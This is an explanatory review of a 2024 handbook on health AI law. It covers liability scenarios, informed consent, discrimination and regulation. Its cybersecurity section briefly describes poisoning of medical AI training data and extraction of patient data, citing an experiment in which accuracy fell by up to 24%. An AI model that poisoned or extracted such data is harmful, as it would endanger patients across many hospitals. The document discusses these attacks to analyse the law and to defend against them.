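# The Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law (2024), edited by Barry Solaiman and I. Glenn Cohen

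## What the handbook covers and who wrote it

The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) is a collection of 22 chapters on how law and ethics apply to artificial intelligence in health care. Barry Solaiman and I. Glenn Cohen edited it, and the academic publisher Edward Elgar released it on 16 July 2024. It has a little over 420 pages. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Qatar paid for open access, so anyone can read, download and share the book for free. The licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0) does not allow commercial use or the sharing of adapted versions, including translations, without permission.

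The handbook is part of Edward Elgar's *Research Handbooks in Health and Medical Law* series, for which the publisher commissions new chapters. The hardback lists at £205 and the e-book at £48, so the free edition is useful to readers without a university library.

Solaiman and Cohen both teach law. When the book came out, Solaiman was an assistant dean and assistant professor at HBKU's College of Law, and taught medical ethics as an adjunct at Weill Cornell Medicine in Qatar. Cohen was deputy dean of Harvard Law School and faculty director of its Petrie-Flom Center, which works on health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics.

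### Basic concepts

Medical AI is software that helps diagnose, treat or monitor patients or run health services. Developers usually build it with machine learning, fitting a model to example data instead of writing out every rule. A survey cited in Solaiman's *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used AI in 2023.

A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm keeps changing as it processes new data, so the same scan might get one reading in January and another in March. Medical device rules were developed around locked products, and a regulator's test of an adaptive algorithm in January does not cover the March version. A locked algorithm can still become less accurate if a hospital's patients or scanners change.

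Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treat some software as a medical device, even when it comes with no hardware. The classification usually depends on the purpose the maker states. A program whose stated purpose is detecting tumours is a device, and its maker has to show that it is safe and works before selling it. An app for general "wellness" may fall outside the rules altogether, even if people use it in much the same way.

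The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine. That falls largely to malpractice law, which covers negligence by health professionals. An injured patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is the care a competent physician of the same speciality would give, and that this failure caused the injury. If software comes to outperform doctors, courts may have to decide whether competent care includes following it.

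Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care after the doctor has given them the information the law requires. Solaiman writes that patients in Western countries decide individually, while in China and the Middle East families often take part in the decision or make it. Wherever consent depends on an explanation, a doctor has a problem if nobody can work out why AI software recommended a treatment.

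### How the editors arranged the book

In the opening chapter, *A framework for health, AI and the law* (2024), Solaiman and Cohen trace the history of the field, explain the logic of the book's four parts, offer a framework that connects their themes, and discuss the field's future directions. In his 2025 article, Solaiman dates the current phase of that history to about 2020. Legal scholars identified the problems, mostly in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as malpractice. Bodies such as the World Health Organization wrote non-binding guidelines. Binding law specific to AI came last, with the European Union's AI Act, published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, four days before the handbook's publication date. Most of the contributors therefore had few AI statutes and hardly any court rulings to draw on, and were applying older law to new software.

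Part I (chapters 2 to 5) covers particular uses of AI and the legal problems each might cause. Part II (chapters 6 to 11) covers legal problems that arise across many uses: discrimination, data protection, the security of health data, liability, informed consent and intellectual property. Part III (chapters 12 to 14) discusses how people should reason morally about medical AI, with one chapter each on secular, Christian and Islamic ethics.

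Part IV (chapters 15 to 22) takes up more than a third of the book and is about who governs medical AI and by what rules. One chapter covers international organisations. The others cover the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, three Gulf states (Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao Greater Bay Area of China, Singapore and South Korea.

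Several chapters on general topics concentrate on the law of one country or region. Three of the four chapters on uses focus on European law. The title of Part II names no country, but its liability chapter is about the United States, and Cohen and Slottje (2024) survey American law in its consent chapter. Part II therefore has little on European malpractice law.

### The chapters on uses of AI

Abeer Malik and Solaiman open Part I with a chapter on the ethical and legal implications of software used in hospital administration and management. Tom Goffin and Sofia Palmieri close it with a chapter on the European approach to regulating smart healthcare robots. The two chapters in between show how much the legal questions depend on what the software does.

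*Facial recognition AI technology in healthcare and the law*, by Vera Lúcia Raposo, covers more uses than the technology's name suggests. The software measures a face in a photo or video and converts the measurements into a template, a mathematical representation of the features. A hospital can confirm a patient's identity by comparing the new template with one it already holds for that person. If a patient arrives unconscious and without papers, the hospital has to search a database of many people's templates instead. Raposo expects this to speed up admission, link patients to their records and prevent surgery on the wrong person.

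Other systems analyze faces for medical information. Some detect the subtle facial traits of rare genetic conditions such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and others track pain in newborns and in adults who cannot describe it.

Raposo stresses that every such result is a probability. The software estimates how likely it is that the patient at the desk is the person in the file, and somebody has to decide what probability is high enough. That threshold should presumably be higher for a blood transfusion than for waiting-room check-in.

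The case is weakest on emotions. Raposo suggests that facial recognition could help detect depression and missed medication, and burnout in hospital staff. But a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which Raposo cites, found that facial movements do not reliably show what people feel. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a hospital would have to argue that its burnout monitor fits the exception.

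In *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen start with the example of an insulin pump that malfunctions under attack. Pumps without AI have the same weakness. According to the chapter, AI adds a further risk because many devices may share a model, and an attacker who damages that model can harm patients well beyond one hospital's network.

They focus on three kinds of attack. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. Social engineering means tricking people, for example with a fake email that asks for a password. Extraction means stealing a system's source code or its training data, which may include patients' records.

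Biasin and colleagues' main evidence on poisoning is a 2015 experiment in which Mehran Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues added malicious entries to health care datasets. The accuracy of the resulting models fell by as much as 24%. Biasin and colleagues think a similar fall is likely in the real world. That seems too confident, because a real attacker would first have to reach the training data, and they know of no successful attack of this kind. The experiment is good evidence that poisoned data would do damage, but little evidence of how often attackers will manage to poison it.

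The chapter's legal questions come from overlapping EU laws. A cyberattack might oblige a company to report under both the medical device rules and NIS 2, the EU's newer cybersecurity directive. The three ask how to interpret these duties together, how the AI Act's security requirements fit with those for medical devices, and what follows from the EU's changing definition of critical infrastructure. They describe NIS 2 as a proposal, although the EU adopted it in December 2022, nineteen months before the handbook came out. Their reference for the AI Act dates from March 2024, so this looks like a missed update rather than the result of an early deadline. Readers who rely on the chapter for current law would need to check that it is up to date.

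### What changed since the 2020 survey

Gerke, Minssen and Cohen (2020) covered many of the handbook's topics four years before it was published. Their chapter in a book on AI in health care, *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Healthcare*, sorted the field into four ethical challenges and five legal ones. All three also wrote for the handbook, which helps explain the overlap.

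| Issue | Gerke and colleagues | The handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Legal | Legal (chapter 9) |
| Intellectual property | Legal | Legal (chapter 11) |
| Data protection and privacy | Ethical and legal | Legal (chapter 7) |
| Cybersecurity | Legal | Uses (chapter 4, devices) and legal (chapter 8, health data) |
| Informed consent | Ethical | Legal (chapter 10) |
| Bias and fairness | Ethical | Legal (chapter 6) |
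| Safety and effectiveness | Legal; safety also ethical | No legal chapter of its own; mainly a matter for the chapters on device regulation in Part IV |

The 2020 list classed consent and bias as ethical issues, but the 2024 handbook gives each a chapter among the legal issues. That raises the harder question of whether a patient could sue a hospital or a developer over them, and under which law. The change in label is easy to overstate, since consent was a legal doctrine long before anyone applied AI to medicine. Still, a full chapter has more room to work through the doctrine than one heading in a survey.

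The geographic coverage changed more. Gerke and colleagues analysed US and European law. The handbook adds the Gulf and several Asian jurisdictions, and it also introduces religious ethics.

### The contributors and the gaps

Thirty-six people wrote the book, counting the editors. Most are academic lawyers. The exceptions include the philosophers Rune Nyrup and Beba Cibralic, who wrote the chapter on secular ethics; Mohammed Ghaly, a scholar of Islam and biomedical ethics; and the bioethicist Effy Vayena, who wrote the chapter on international organisations with two others. Most contributors work in Europe or the United States, with a smaller group in Qatar and a few in East and South-East Asia.

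Solaiman co-wrote five chapters and Cohen three. Both worked on the opening chapter, so seven of the 22 have at least one editor as an author. HBKU contributed authors as well as funding. Ghaly teaches there, as do Zachary Calo, who wrote on Christian ethics, and Georgios Dimitropoulos, who wrote with Solaiman on using blockchain to secure health data. This probably helps explain the book's attention to the Gulf and to Islamic ethics, subjects that a purely American or European team might well have left out.

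The handbook also has no chapter on India, Japan, Canada, Australia, or any country in Africa or Latin America. It covers China only through the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and Macao, each with its own legal system, but only one mainland province. The publisher fairly describes the governance chapters as spanning Asia, Europe and the US. Its promise to cover the influence of "major religious and secular ethical traditions" is less accurate, because Christianity and Islam are the only religions with chapters. There are no comparable chapters on Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism or Confucian thought. A chapter on Confucian thought would have been useful, given how differently Chinese families take part in consent.

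These absences limit how far a reader can generalise from the book. Nearly all the national chapters are about places with money and a working regulator. A country with few specialists and no well-staffed device regulator faces different choices from Singapore or the EU. The chapter on international organisations may fill part of the gap, since the World Health Organization also writes guidance for poorer countries.

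No chapter title mentions generative AI, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, probably because work on the book began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A footnote in Raposo's chapter records a web page she consulted in March of that year. The omission is now a weakness, because general-purpose chatbots are hard to reconcile with the idea that a maker's stated purpose decides whether software is a medical device. People ask chatbots about their symptoms whatever purpose the maker states.

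### Reception

Two legal scholars endorsed the book in the publisher's publicity. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore praised its survey of practices, ethical frameworks and emerging laws. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it "the field's essential reference point". Publishers ask for such endorsements and print the ones they like, so they show that respected people were willing to back the book, but they are much weaker evidence of its quality than a critical review. Solaiman has since cited the handbook as covering the legal issues in more detail than the 2020 survey. He is right, although as co-editor he is not a neutral judge.

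## Who is liable when medical AI injures a patient

Chapter 9 of the handbook covers who has to pay when medical AI contributes to an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2022) first circulated it as a working paper, *Liability for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, and later updated it for the book. They discuss the liability of physicians, hospitals and developers in turn, almost entirely under American law. When they wrote, they knew of no court that had directly decided a case on medical AI, so they predict how judges will apply the general rules of negligence and product liability. A patient can also sue over a failure to obtain informed consent, the subject of chapter 10.

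In any of these claims, the patient has to prove what caused the injury. This is already difficult in medicine because a sick patient might have got worse anyway. The Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law predicts that it will become harder when nobody can explain the software's recommendation.

### The migraine example

The chapter's main example is a patient with chronic migraines. The standard of care is a drug the authors call Oldrug, which has moderate side effects. The alternative, Newdrug, is approved only for a different use in cancer patients. Observational studies suggest it may reduce migraines dramatically, but it can have severe side effects, and prescribing it for migraines falls outside the standard of care. An AI system built into the patient's electronic record recommends one of the two drugs. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the physician may follow or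 reject it.

| Scenario | AI recommends | AI is | Physician prescribes | Patient | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Right | Oldrug (follows) | Healed | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Right | Newdrug (rejects) | Injured | Probably |
| 3 | Oldrug | Wrong | Oldrug (follows) | Injured | Probably not |
| 4 | Oldrug | Wrong | Newdrug (rejects) | Healed | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Right | Newdrug (follows) | Healed | No |
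| 6 | Newdrug | Right | Oldrug (rejects) | Injured | Probably not, but this could change |
| 7 | Newdrug | Wrong | Newdrug (follows) | Injured | Probably, but this could change |
| 8 | Newdrug | Wrong | Oldrug (rejects) | Healed | No |

The two columns about the AI don't affect the last one. A physician who prescribes Oldrug is not liable even if the patient comes to harm, but is liable for prescribing Newdrug unless it works. The safest course for a physician worried about a lawsuit is therefore to prescribe Oldrug whatever the software recommends, and to treat its advice as confirmation at most.

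Software used like this can still save time, for example by finding the relevant guideline. But patients don't benefit when it finds something better than standard care, and hospitals have less reason to buy the software. Gerke made the same argument to Medical Economics in *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025).

### Two outcomes that could change

In scenario 6, the physician rejects the AI's good advice, prescribes the standard drug and injures the patient. The law protects that physician today. The physician could lose this protection if following AI became part of the standard of care, but Price and colleagues think this unlikely in the near future because of the "respectable minority" doctrine. Under that doctrine, a physician who practises as a respectable minority of colleagues do is usually not negligent, even if the practice is outdated.

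In scenario 7, the physician follows bad AI advice and prescribes Newdrug. The same doctrine could help this physician once enough respected colleagues also rely on AI. The authors expect this protection to come before any liability for refusing AI. That makes sense, because the protection requires only a minority of physicians to follow AI, while refusing it would become negligent only after nearly the whole profession had adopted it. Until that minority exists, early adopters face the greater legal risk.

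The authors expect the standard of care to change one speciality at a time. FDA authorisation, practice guidelines and the recommendations of learned societies will influence it, but in the end courts will ask expert witnesses what competent physicians actually do.

Jurors may be more willing than current legal doctrine to accept a physician's reliance on AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults and analysed 1,356 responses. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a physician treating ovarian cancer who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The patient received either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician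 could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans.

| What the physician did | Matching scenario | Tobia and colleagues (survey in 2020) | Tacconelli and colleagues (survey in 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 3 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
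| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 7 | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose | 6 | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 2 | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the 2020 survey, agreeing with the AI raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants therefore cared about both, a pattern Tobia and colleagues call the "follow-both" model, but they cared more about agreement with the AI. By 2023 the two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Agreement with the AI still mattered more, but participants were much more forgiving of physicians who overruled it.

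These numbers may not reflect trust in AI. Every story ends in harm, so when a physician rejected the advice, the advice looked right in hindsight. Participants may simply have disliked seeing a good warning ignored. They also heard no expert witnesses, and as Price and colleagues point out, most malpractice cases never reach a jury.

Physicians' opinions probably matter more than lay opinions, since the standard of care depends on what physicians do. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 physicians at German university hospitals, who rated accepting nonstandard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, and physicians like these could fill that role. The sample was smaller than the researchers had wanted, but it provides better evidence than the lay samples that professional norms might change.

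In more recent mock-jury research, participants sided with the patient more often when AI had caught a condition the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. When the AI had caught it, 72.9% sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed and 78.7% over a missed lung cancer, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist after learning the system's error rate, so a defence lawyer would presumably want that rate in evidence.

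### How long ignoring good advice will stay safe

Scenario 6 matters more as the software improves. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft report in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was up to 85% accurate on a set of case studies. Experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that.

Berz writes that a gap that wide does not by itself change the standard of care under English law. She argues that a doctor should have a duty to use or rely on an AI system only when a health institution has endorsed it and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. A high average score does not show whether the software is right about a particular patient, and it can hide poor results for minority groups.

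English law has a way to adapt to medical AI faster. Since *Bolam* (1957), its courts have accepted treatment that a responsible body of medical opinion supports. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A judge could in principle find no logical basis for refusing even to consult a far more accurate AI system. American doctrine, as Price and colleagues describe it, gives more protection to doctors who follow customary practice.

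Physicians seem likely to face a duty to consult the software and think about its answer well before any duty to obey it. Price and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide for a pregnant patient's mild nausea. No sensible standard of care would require a physician to prescribe it. They leave open the harder question of how much checking the law can expect when the physician cannot see the software's reasoning.

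Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau raised the opposite concern in 2019. They argued that malpractice law would eventually require physicians to use superior machines, and that physicians who always deferred to the machines would lose their skills. If the software then became less accurate as patients and treatments changed, nobody would be able to correct it. Price and colleagues think this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the respectable minority doctrine lets physicians continue to practice without AI.

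Their reply addresses only legal pressure. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, points out that routine reliance can also erode skills. A doctrine that allows a physician to refuse the software does not protect her skills if she uses it every day for convenience.

### Hospitals

A hospital can be liable for its staff's negligence or for its own. Employers are generally liable for what employees do at work, under a rule called *respondeat superior*, so a hospital can be liable for a nurse's careless use of AI. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, but a hospital can still be liable for their negligence under apparent authority if it presented the physician as its agent and the patient relied on that. Some courts have also required proof that the patient would otherwise have refused care, but the trend is against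 this requirement.

The legal scholar Scott Schweikart has suggested that a hospital could not be vicariously liable for a fully autonomous AI, because the AI would be outside its control. Price and colleagues agree that *respondeat superior* would not apply, but they think apparent authority probably still would, since it does not depend on control.

A hospital could itself be negligent in how it chose the software. American hospitals have to check physicians' competence before admitting them to the staff, and then typically every two years. A patient might argue that buying an AI system is like hiring, and that the hospital should have looked into the system's past errors, its certification and how well it fits the existing staff. Courts may find the comparison far-fetched. Even if they accept it, they would judge the hospital against what an average hospital does, and there is little settled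 practice to compare it with.

Price and colleagues are more doubtful about negligent supervision, which would require a hospital to monitor treatment decisions as physicians make them. Courts are wary of imposing that duty even for human staff. In *Parker v St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a badly designed jaw implant, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the product. Price and colleagues would rather not extend that possible duty to AI, because hospitals often lack the expertise to evaluate it.

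### Developers

The authors' example here is a Black patient with cancer who gets the wrong dose because the developer trained its model mainly on data from white patients. To win in negligence, the patient has to prove that the developer owed a duty, breached it and so caused actual harm. Showing carelessness inside a company is hard, which is why American courts developed strict product liability in the 1960s. It covers three kinds of defect:

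- A design defect is present in the plan for the product. Training on too narrow a group of patients might count.
- A manufacturing defect is a departure from that plan during production.
- A marketing defect is a missing warning or poor instructions, such as a label that does not mention the model's unreliability for patients who are not white.

Most courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to health care software because they see it as a service that advises a physician, who then makes the decision. Price and colleagues think this could change as physicians use more systems whose reasoning they cannot check. FDA review might also help patients who sue. The agency regulates devices but not medical services, so it is awkward to call the same software a device for regulation and a service for liability.

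Courts have still decided few cases about injuries from medical AI. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, published a review of 803 court cases and 51 judicial decisions, but these included injuries from ordinary software as well as AI, both inside and outside health care. In November 2026, Bettelheim's sources still saw few established precedents.

The closest case is probably *Sampson v HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023 and the chapter does not cite. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise's software reported his heart ultrasound as normal, and within weeks he died of a different congenital heart condition. The software used fixed screening protocols rather than machine learning, but his widow faced much the same legal obstacles.

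She lost her negligence claim against HeartWise. The law firm Hogan Lovells stresses in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* that HeartWise's licence left final responsibility with the clinic. That is good news for developers, but a careful licence may not protect a developer whose advertising promises more. The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its program, according to Justia's summary of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The company told the court that it sold a screening tool, but its brochure promised patients an end to "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

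In August 2026, MDLinx reported on a newer lawsuit, brought against OpenAI by Scott Winters, a Florida pastor (*Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*). Winters alleges that he relied on ChatGPT for continuing medical guidance and delayed seeking care. OpenAI responded that nobody should use ChatGPT as a substitute for medical care. Whatever the merits of the suit, OpenAI cannot easily argue that a physician made the final decision, because the suit concerns advice that ChatGPT gave directly to a patient.

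### When federal law blocks a claim

Some makers also have a preemption defence, under which federal law displaces state law. Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. A successful injury claim under state law can count as such a requirement, but whether it does has depended largely on how the FDA reviewed the device.

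The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk with no such equivalent. Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to most high-risk devices and requires valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a failed pacemaker that had been cleared through the 510(k) process. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a catheter with premarket approval had ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery, and the Court held that federal law blocked his claims about its safety and effectiveness. The Court has not settled whether federal law also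 blocks such claims about De Novo devices, and the authors see arguments both ways.

When Price and colleagues checked the FDA's list in May 2024, almost all AI devices on the American market had come through 510(k), and only three had premarket approval. Most makers therefore cannot use *Riegel* as a defense. Some decision-support software is not legally a device at all, so section 521 does not protect its makers either. But patients still have to overcome the courts' tendency to treat software as a service.

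### The European directives

The chapter's conclusion mentions two proposals the European Commission made in September 2022. One has become law as Directive 2024/2853, which revises the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without proof of fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. Patients in the EU will thus have a claim against software makers that most American courts have been unwilling to recognise.

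The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to make fault-based claims easier to bring. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

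The proposal's withdrawal may matter less to the migraine patient than it seems. Berz notes that the proposal assumed a clinician acting on AI advice raised no special difficulty for liability. She disagrees with that assumption, but because of it, even the full package would have left most of the chapter's eight scenarios to national malpractice law.

### How liability affects whether hospitals adopt AI

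The chapter closes with a hypothetical in which 150 injuries occur and physicians, hospitals and developers are each liable for 50. When a hospital then introduces AI, physicians can blame the system for errors they would previously have been liable for, and the hospital takes over their share.

If the AI cuts injuries by 60%, from 150 to 60, the hospital is liable for 40 and developers for 20. The hospital is better off, because it was previously liable for 50. If the AI cuts injuries by only 40%, 90 remain and the hospital is liable for 60, ten more than before, although 60 fewer patients are harmed. On these figures the hospital breaks even if injuries fall by 50%, so a hospital that considered only its legal costs would reject software that prevented 49% of them.

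In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose a reform that might solve this problem. They would apply enterprise liability to hospitals, making them broadly liable for negligent injuries anywhere in the hospital system. They reason that the same AI can perform very differently from one place to another, so someone has to adapt and monitor it locally. A hospital can do that only with the right information, so liability would shift to a developer that keeps this information secret.

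Under the proposal, hospitals would carry the physicians' share of liability with or without AI, so any improvement in safety would save them money. In the chapter's example, the hospital would start with liability for 100 of the 150 injuries, and a 40% fall would reduce that to 60. This would remove the disincentive in the original example, where adopting AI shifts liability to the hospital.

In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, is seeking laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. If a hospital requires a particular product, the AMA thinks the hospital should share responsibility for harmful errors. That seems fair to a physician who had no choice, but it gives the hospital a reason not to require even very good software.

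Contracts and insurance can also change who pays. Price and colleagues mention Digital Diagnostics, which carries malpractice insurance for its system for detecting diabetic eye disease and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has also bought malpractice insurance. According to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, whom Tanner interviewed, hospitals and the leading AI labs still disagree over who will be responsible for more autonomous systems, and for now the responsibility falls on the health system.

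## Informed consent, discrimination and the ethics of medical AI

A physician can meet the standard of care and still face a lawsuit for telling the patient too little before treatment. In chapter 10, Cohen and Slottje consider what American consent law requires of a physician who uses AI.

Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) opens with a patient who has prostate cancer. His physician recommends removing the prostate instead of active surveillance (monitoring the tumour and operating only if it gets worse). She explains the operation and warns him about erectile dysfunction and incontinence, but doesn't mention that an AI system recommended surgery after analysing his age, tumour size and other details in his health record. Cohen asks whether the patient has given informed consent.

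### What a physician must disclose

To win an informed consent claim, a patient has to prove that the physician had a duty to disclose a risk and didn't, that the risk caused harm, and that a reasonable patient who knew of it would have decided differently. Emergencies and a few other situations excuse the physician.

US states are split roughly evenly between two tests of what a physician must disclose. Under the physician-based test, which the Kansas Supreme Court used in *Natanson v Kline* (1960), she must disclose what a reasonable physician would tell a patient in similar circumstances. Under the patient-based test, she must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding on treatment, which lawyers call "material" information. The leading case for this test is *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), in which nobody had warned a young man that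 back surgery could paralyse him.

AI fits poorly into both the physician-based and patient-based tests. The physician-based test depends on custom, and a new technology has none. Under the patient-based test, courts mostly treat the diagnosis, the treatment, the alternatives and their risks as material, but not how the physician arrived at her advice. Some states also limit the informed consent requirement to surgery and other invasive procedures. A physician in those states might have to disclose using AI to recommend prostate surgery, but would not have to disclose using it to prescribe HIV-prevention pills.

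The prostate patient's physician warned him that surgery could leave him incontinent. If it did, he would also have to show that relying on the AI was itself a risk, and that a reasonable patient told about it would have refused the operation.

### Why existing law mostly doesn't require disclosure

Cohen concludes that a physician who does not mention AI usually does not breach American consent law. Any recommendation draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the physician's last 30 patients. No court expects her to list them all, and AI may be just one more input.

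He also compares opaque AI to a Magic 8-Ball. A patient would certainly want to know if his physician had consulted one, and she can't explain the AI's answer either. But she may have good reason to believe the AI works. Physicians already prescribe FDA-approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials. This suggests a rule that physicians must disclose their reliance on AI only when nobody has checked that it is reliable. But Cohen points out that a government that wants medical AI checked could simply require the checks.

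Three groups of unusual consent cases give patients better arguments.

| Cases about | Example | How AI might be similar | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute surgeons | *Perna v Pirozzi* (1983): two colleagues operated in place of the surgeon the patient said he had requested | The AI, not the chosen physician, in effect makes the recommendation | The cases concern operations, and AI is often only one input |
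| Conflicts of interest | *Moore v Regents* (1990): a physician hid his plan to develop a cell line from the patient's cells | Something the patient doesn't know about affects the physician's judgement | Hospitals ideally adopt AI to help patients |
| Inexperience | *Johnson v Kokemoor* (1996): a surgeon did not reveal how little experience he had with a dangerous operation | A physician may be able to do the task only with AI | Most courts don't require physicians to disclose inexperience |

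These comparisons become stronger if the physician adopts the AI's advice automatically, if nobody can explain the advice, or if the hospital bought the system to cut costs. A patient also has a better claim if he asks about AI and the physician lies. Cohen isn't certain that courts would accept even these claims, and he notes that few patients will know to ask. More patients probably know to ask now than in 2020, before ChatGPT.

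### Shared decision-making

Cohen and Slottje also find the law uncertain, but they suggest an approach based on shared decision-making, in which the physician and patient choose a treatment together. The physician contributes medical knowledge, and the patient his goals and his views on which risks are worth taking. The 2020 article focuses on whether silence about AI breaches existing law, while the chapter's proposal offers a basis for deciding what a good conversation should include.

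In the prostate example, the AI analysed the patient's age and tumour, but his record probably didn't show whether he feared incontinence more than living with an untreated cancer. A physician who shared the decision with him would have to ask. She would also have a practical reason to mention the AI, because he could then tell her what its recommendation had left out.

This seems more useful than a line on a consent form saying that the hospital uses AI. It is also harder to enforce, because a court can easily check whether a patient signed a form, but not whether a conversation two years earlier gave him a real part in the decision.

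### Later views and new state laws

Gerke, who co-wrote the liability chapter, told Medical Economics in October 2025 that current law still does not require disclosure in most cases. She favours "proportionate transparency", under which the duty to explain grows with the AI's influence on treatment. A physician might say nothing about software that measured a tumour, but would explain software that led her to choose surgery. This fits well with Cohen's exceptions. But the physician has to judge how much the AI influenced her, and she may not know.

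In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) point out that physicians don't usually discuss older decision-support software with patients, such as programs that read electrocardiograms. But they cite surveys suggesting that patients see AI differently. Sixty percent of US adults said a physician's reliance on AI would make them uncomfortable, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to know if AI played a part in their care. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly.

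These figures make it harder to argue that a reasonable patient would consider AI immaterial. But a patient who wants to be told about it might still choose the same treatment, and the patient's claim would then fail on causation, even in a state with the patient-based test.

State legislatures have started to set their own rules. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health providers to label messages that generative AI wrote about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, goes further by requiring practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which the law defines to include recommending a course of treatment from the patient's record. The prostate example fits that definition almost exactly, so the physician would have to disclose the AI in Texas. AB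 3030 would not require her to disclose it in California if she gave the advice herself.

The Texas rule is easier to follow than Gerke's because a physician doesn't have to estimate the AI's influence. But patients may stop paying attention if they get the same notice whether the AI's role was minor or decisive.

### How software can discriminate without using race

Telling patients about AI doesn't help them much if the software never selects them for care. In chapter 6, Jessica Roberts and Peter Salib discuss how health AI can discriminate and what policymakers could do about it. Before the chapter came out, Roberts described some of their proposals in *The Health Equity Machine?*, a contribution to a symposium on Orly Lobel's book *The Equality Machine*.

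Her main example is an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers wanted to predict need, but need is hard to measure, so they predicted cost instead. The Conversation's *Biased AI can be bad for your health* explains that poverty and difficulty getting care often keep African Americans from spending as much on health care as others. The algorithm treated their low spending as a sign of good health. According to Roberts, one study found that such an algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients who could have benefited.

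Training data can cause the same kind of harm. Physicians often underdiagnose and undertreat pain in women and in patients of colour, so a model that learns from physicians' records will underestimate these patients' pain too. A model also can't learn about a group that its data leaves out. For example, a program for spotting cancerous moles needs images of many skin tones.

The hardest case is a model that makes accurate predictions. Some clinics use software that double-books appointments when it predicts that a patient will not come. Patients of colour miss more appointments because of obstacles outside their control, so the software double-books them more often. Even if the predictions are accurate, patients who do come have to share their slot. Better data would not solve this, because the harm comes from how the clinic uses the predictions.

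### What US anti-discrimination law covers

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Lawyers distinguish intentional discrimination from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. The cost-based algorithm is an example of disparate impact, since it could harm Black patients without its designers intending to.

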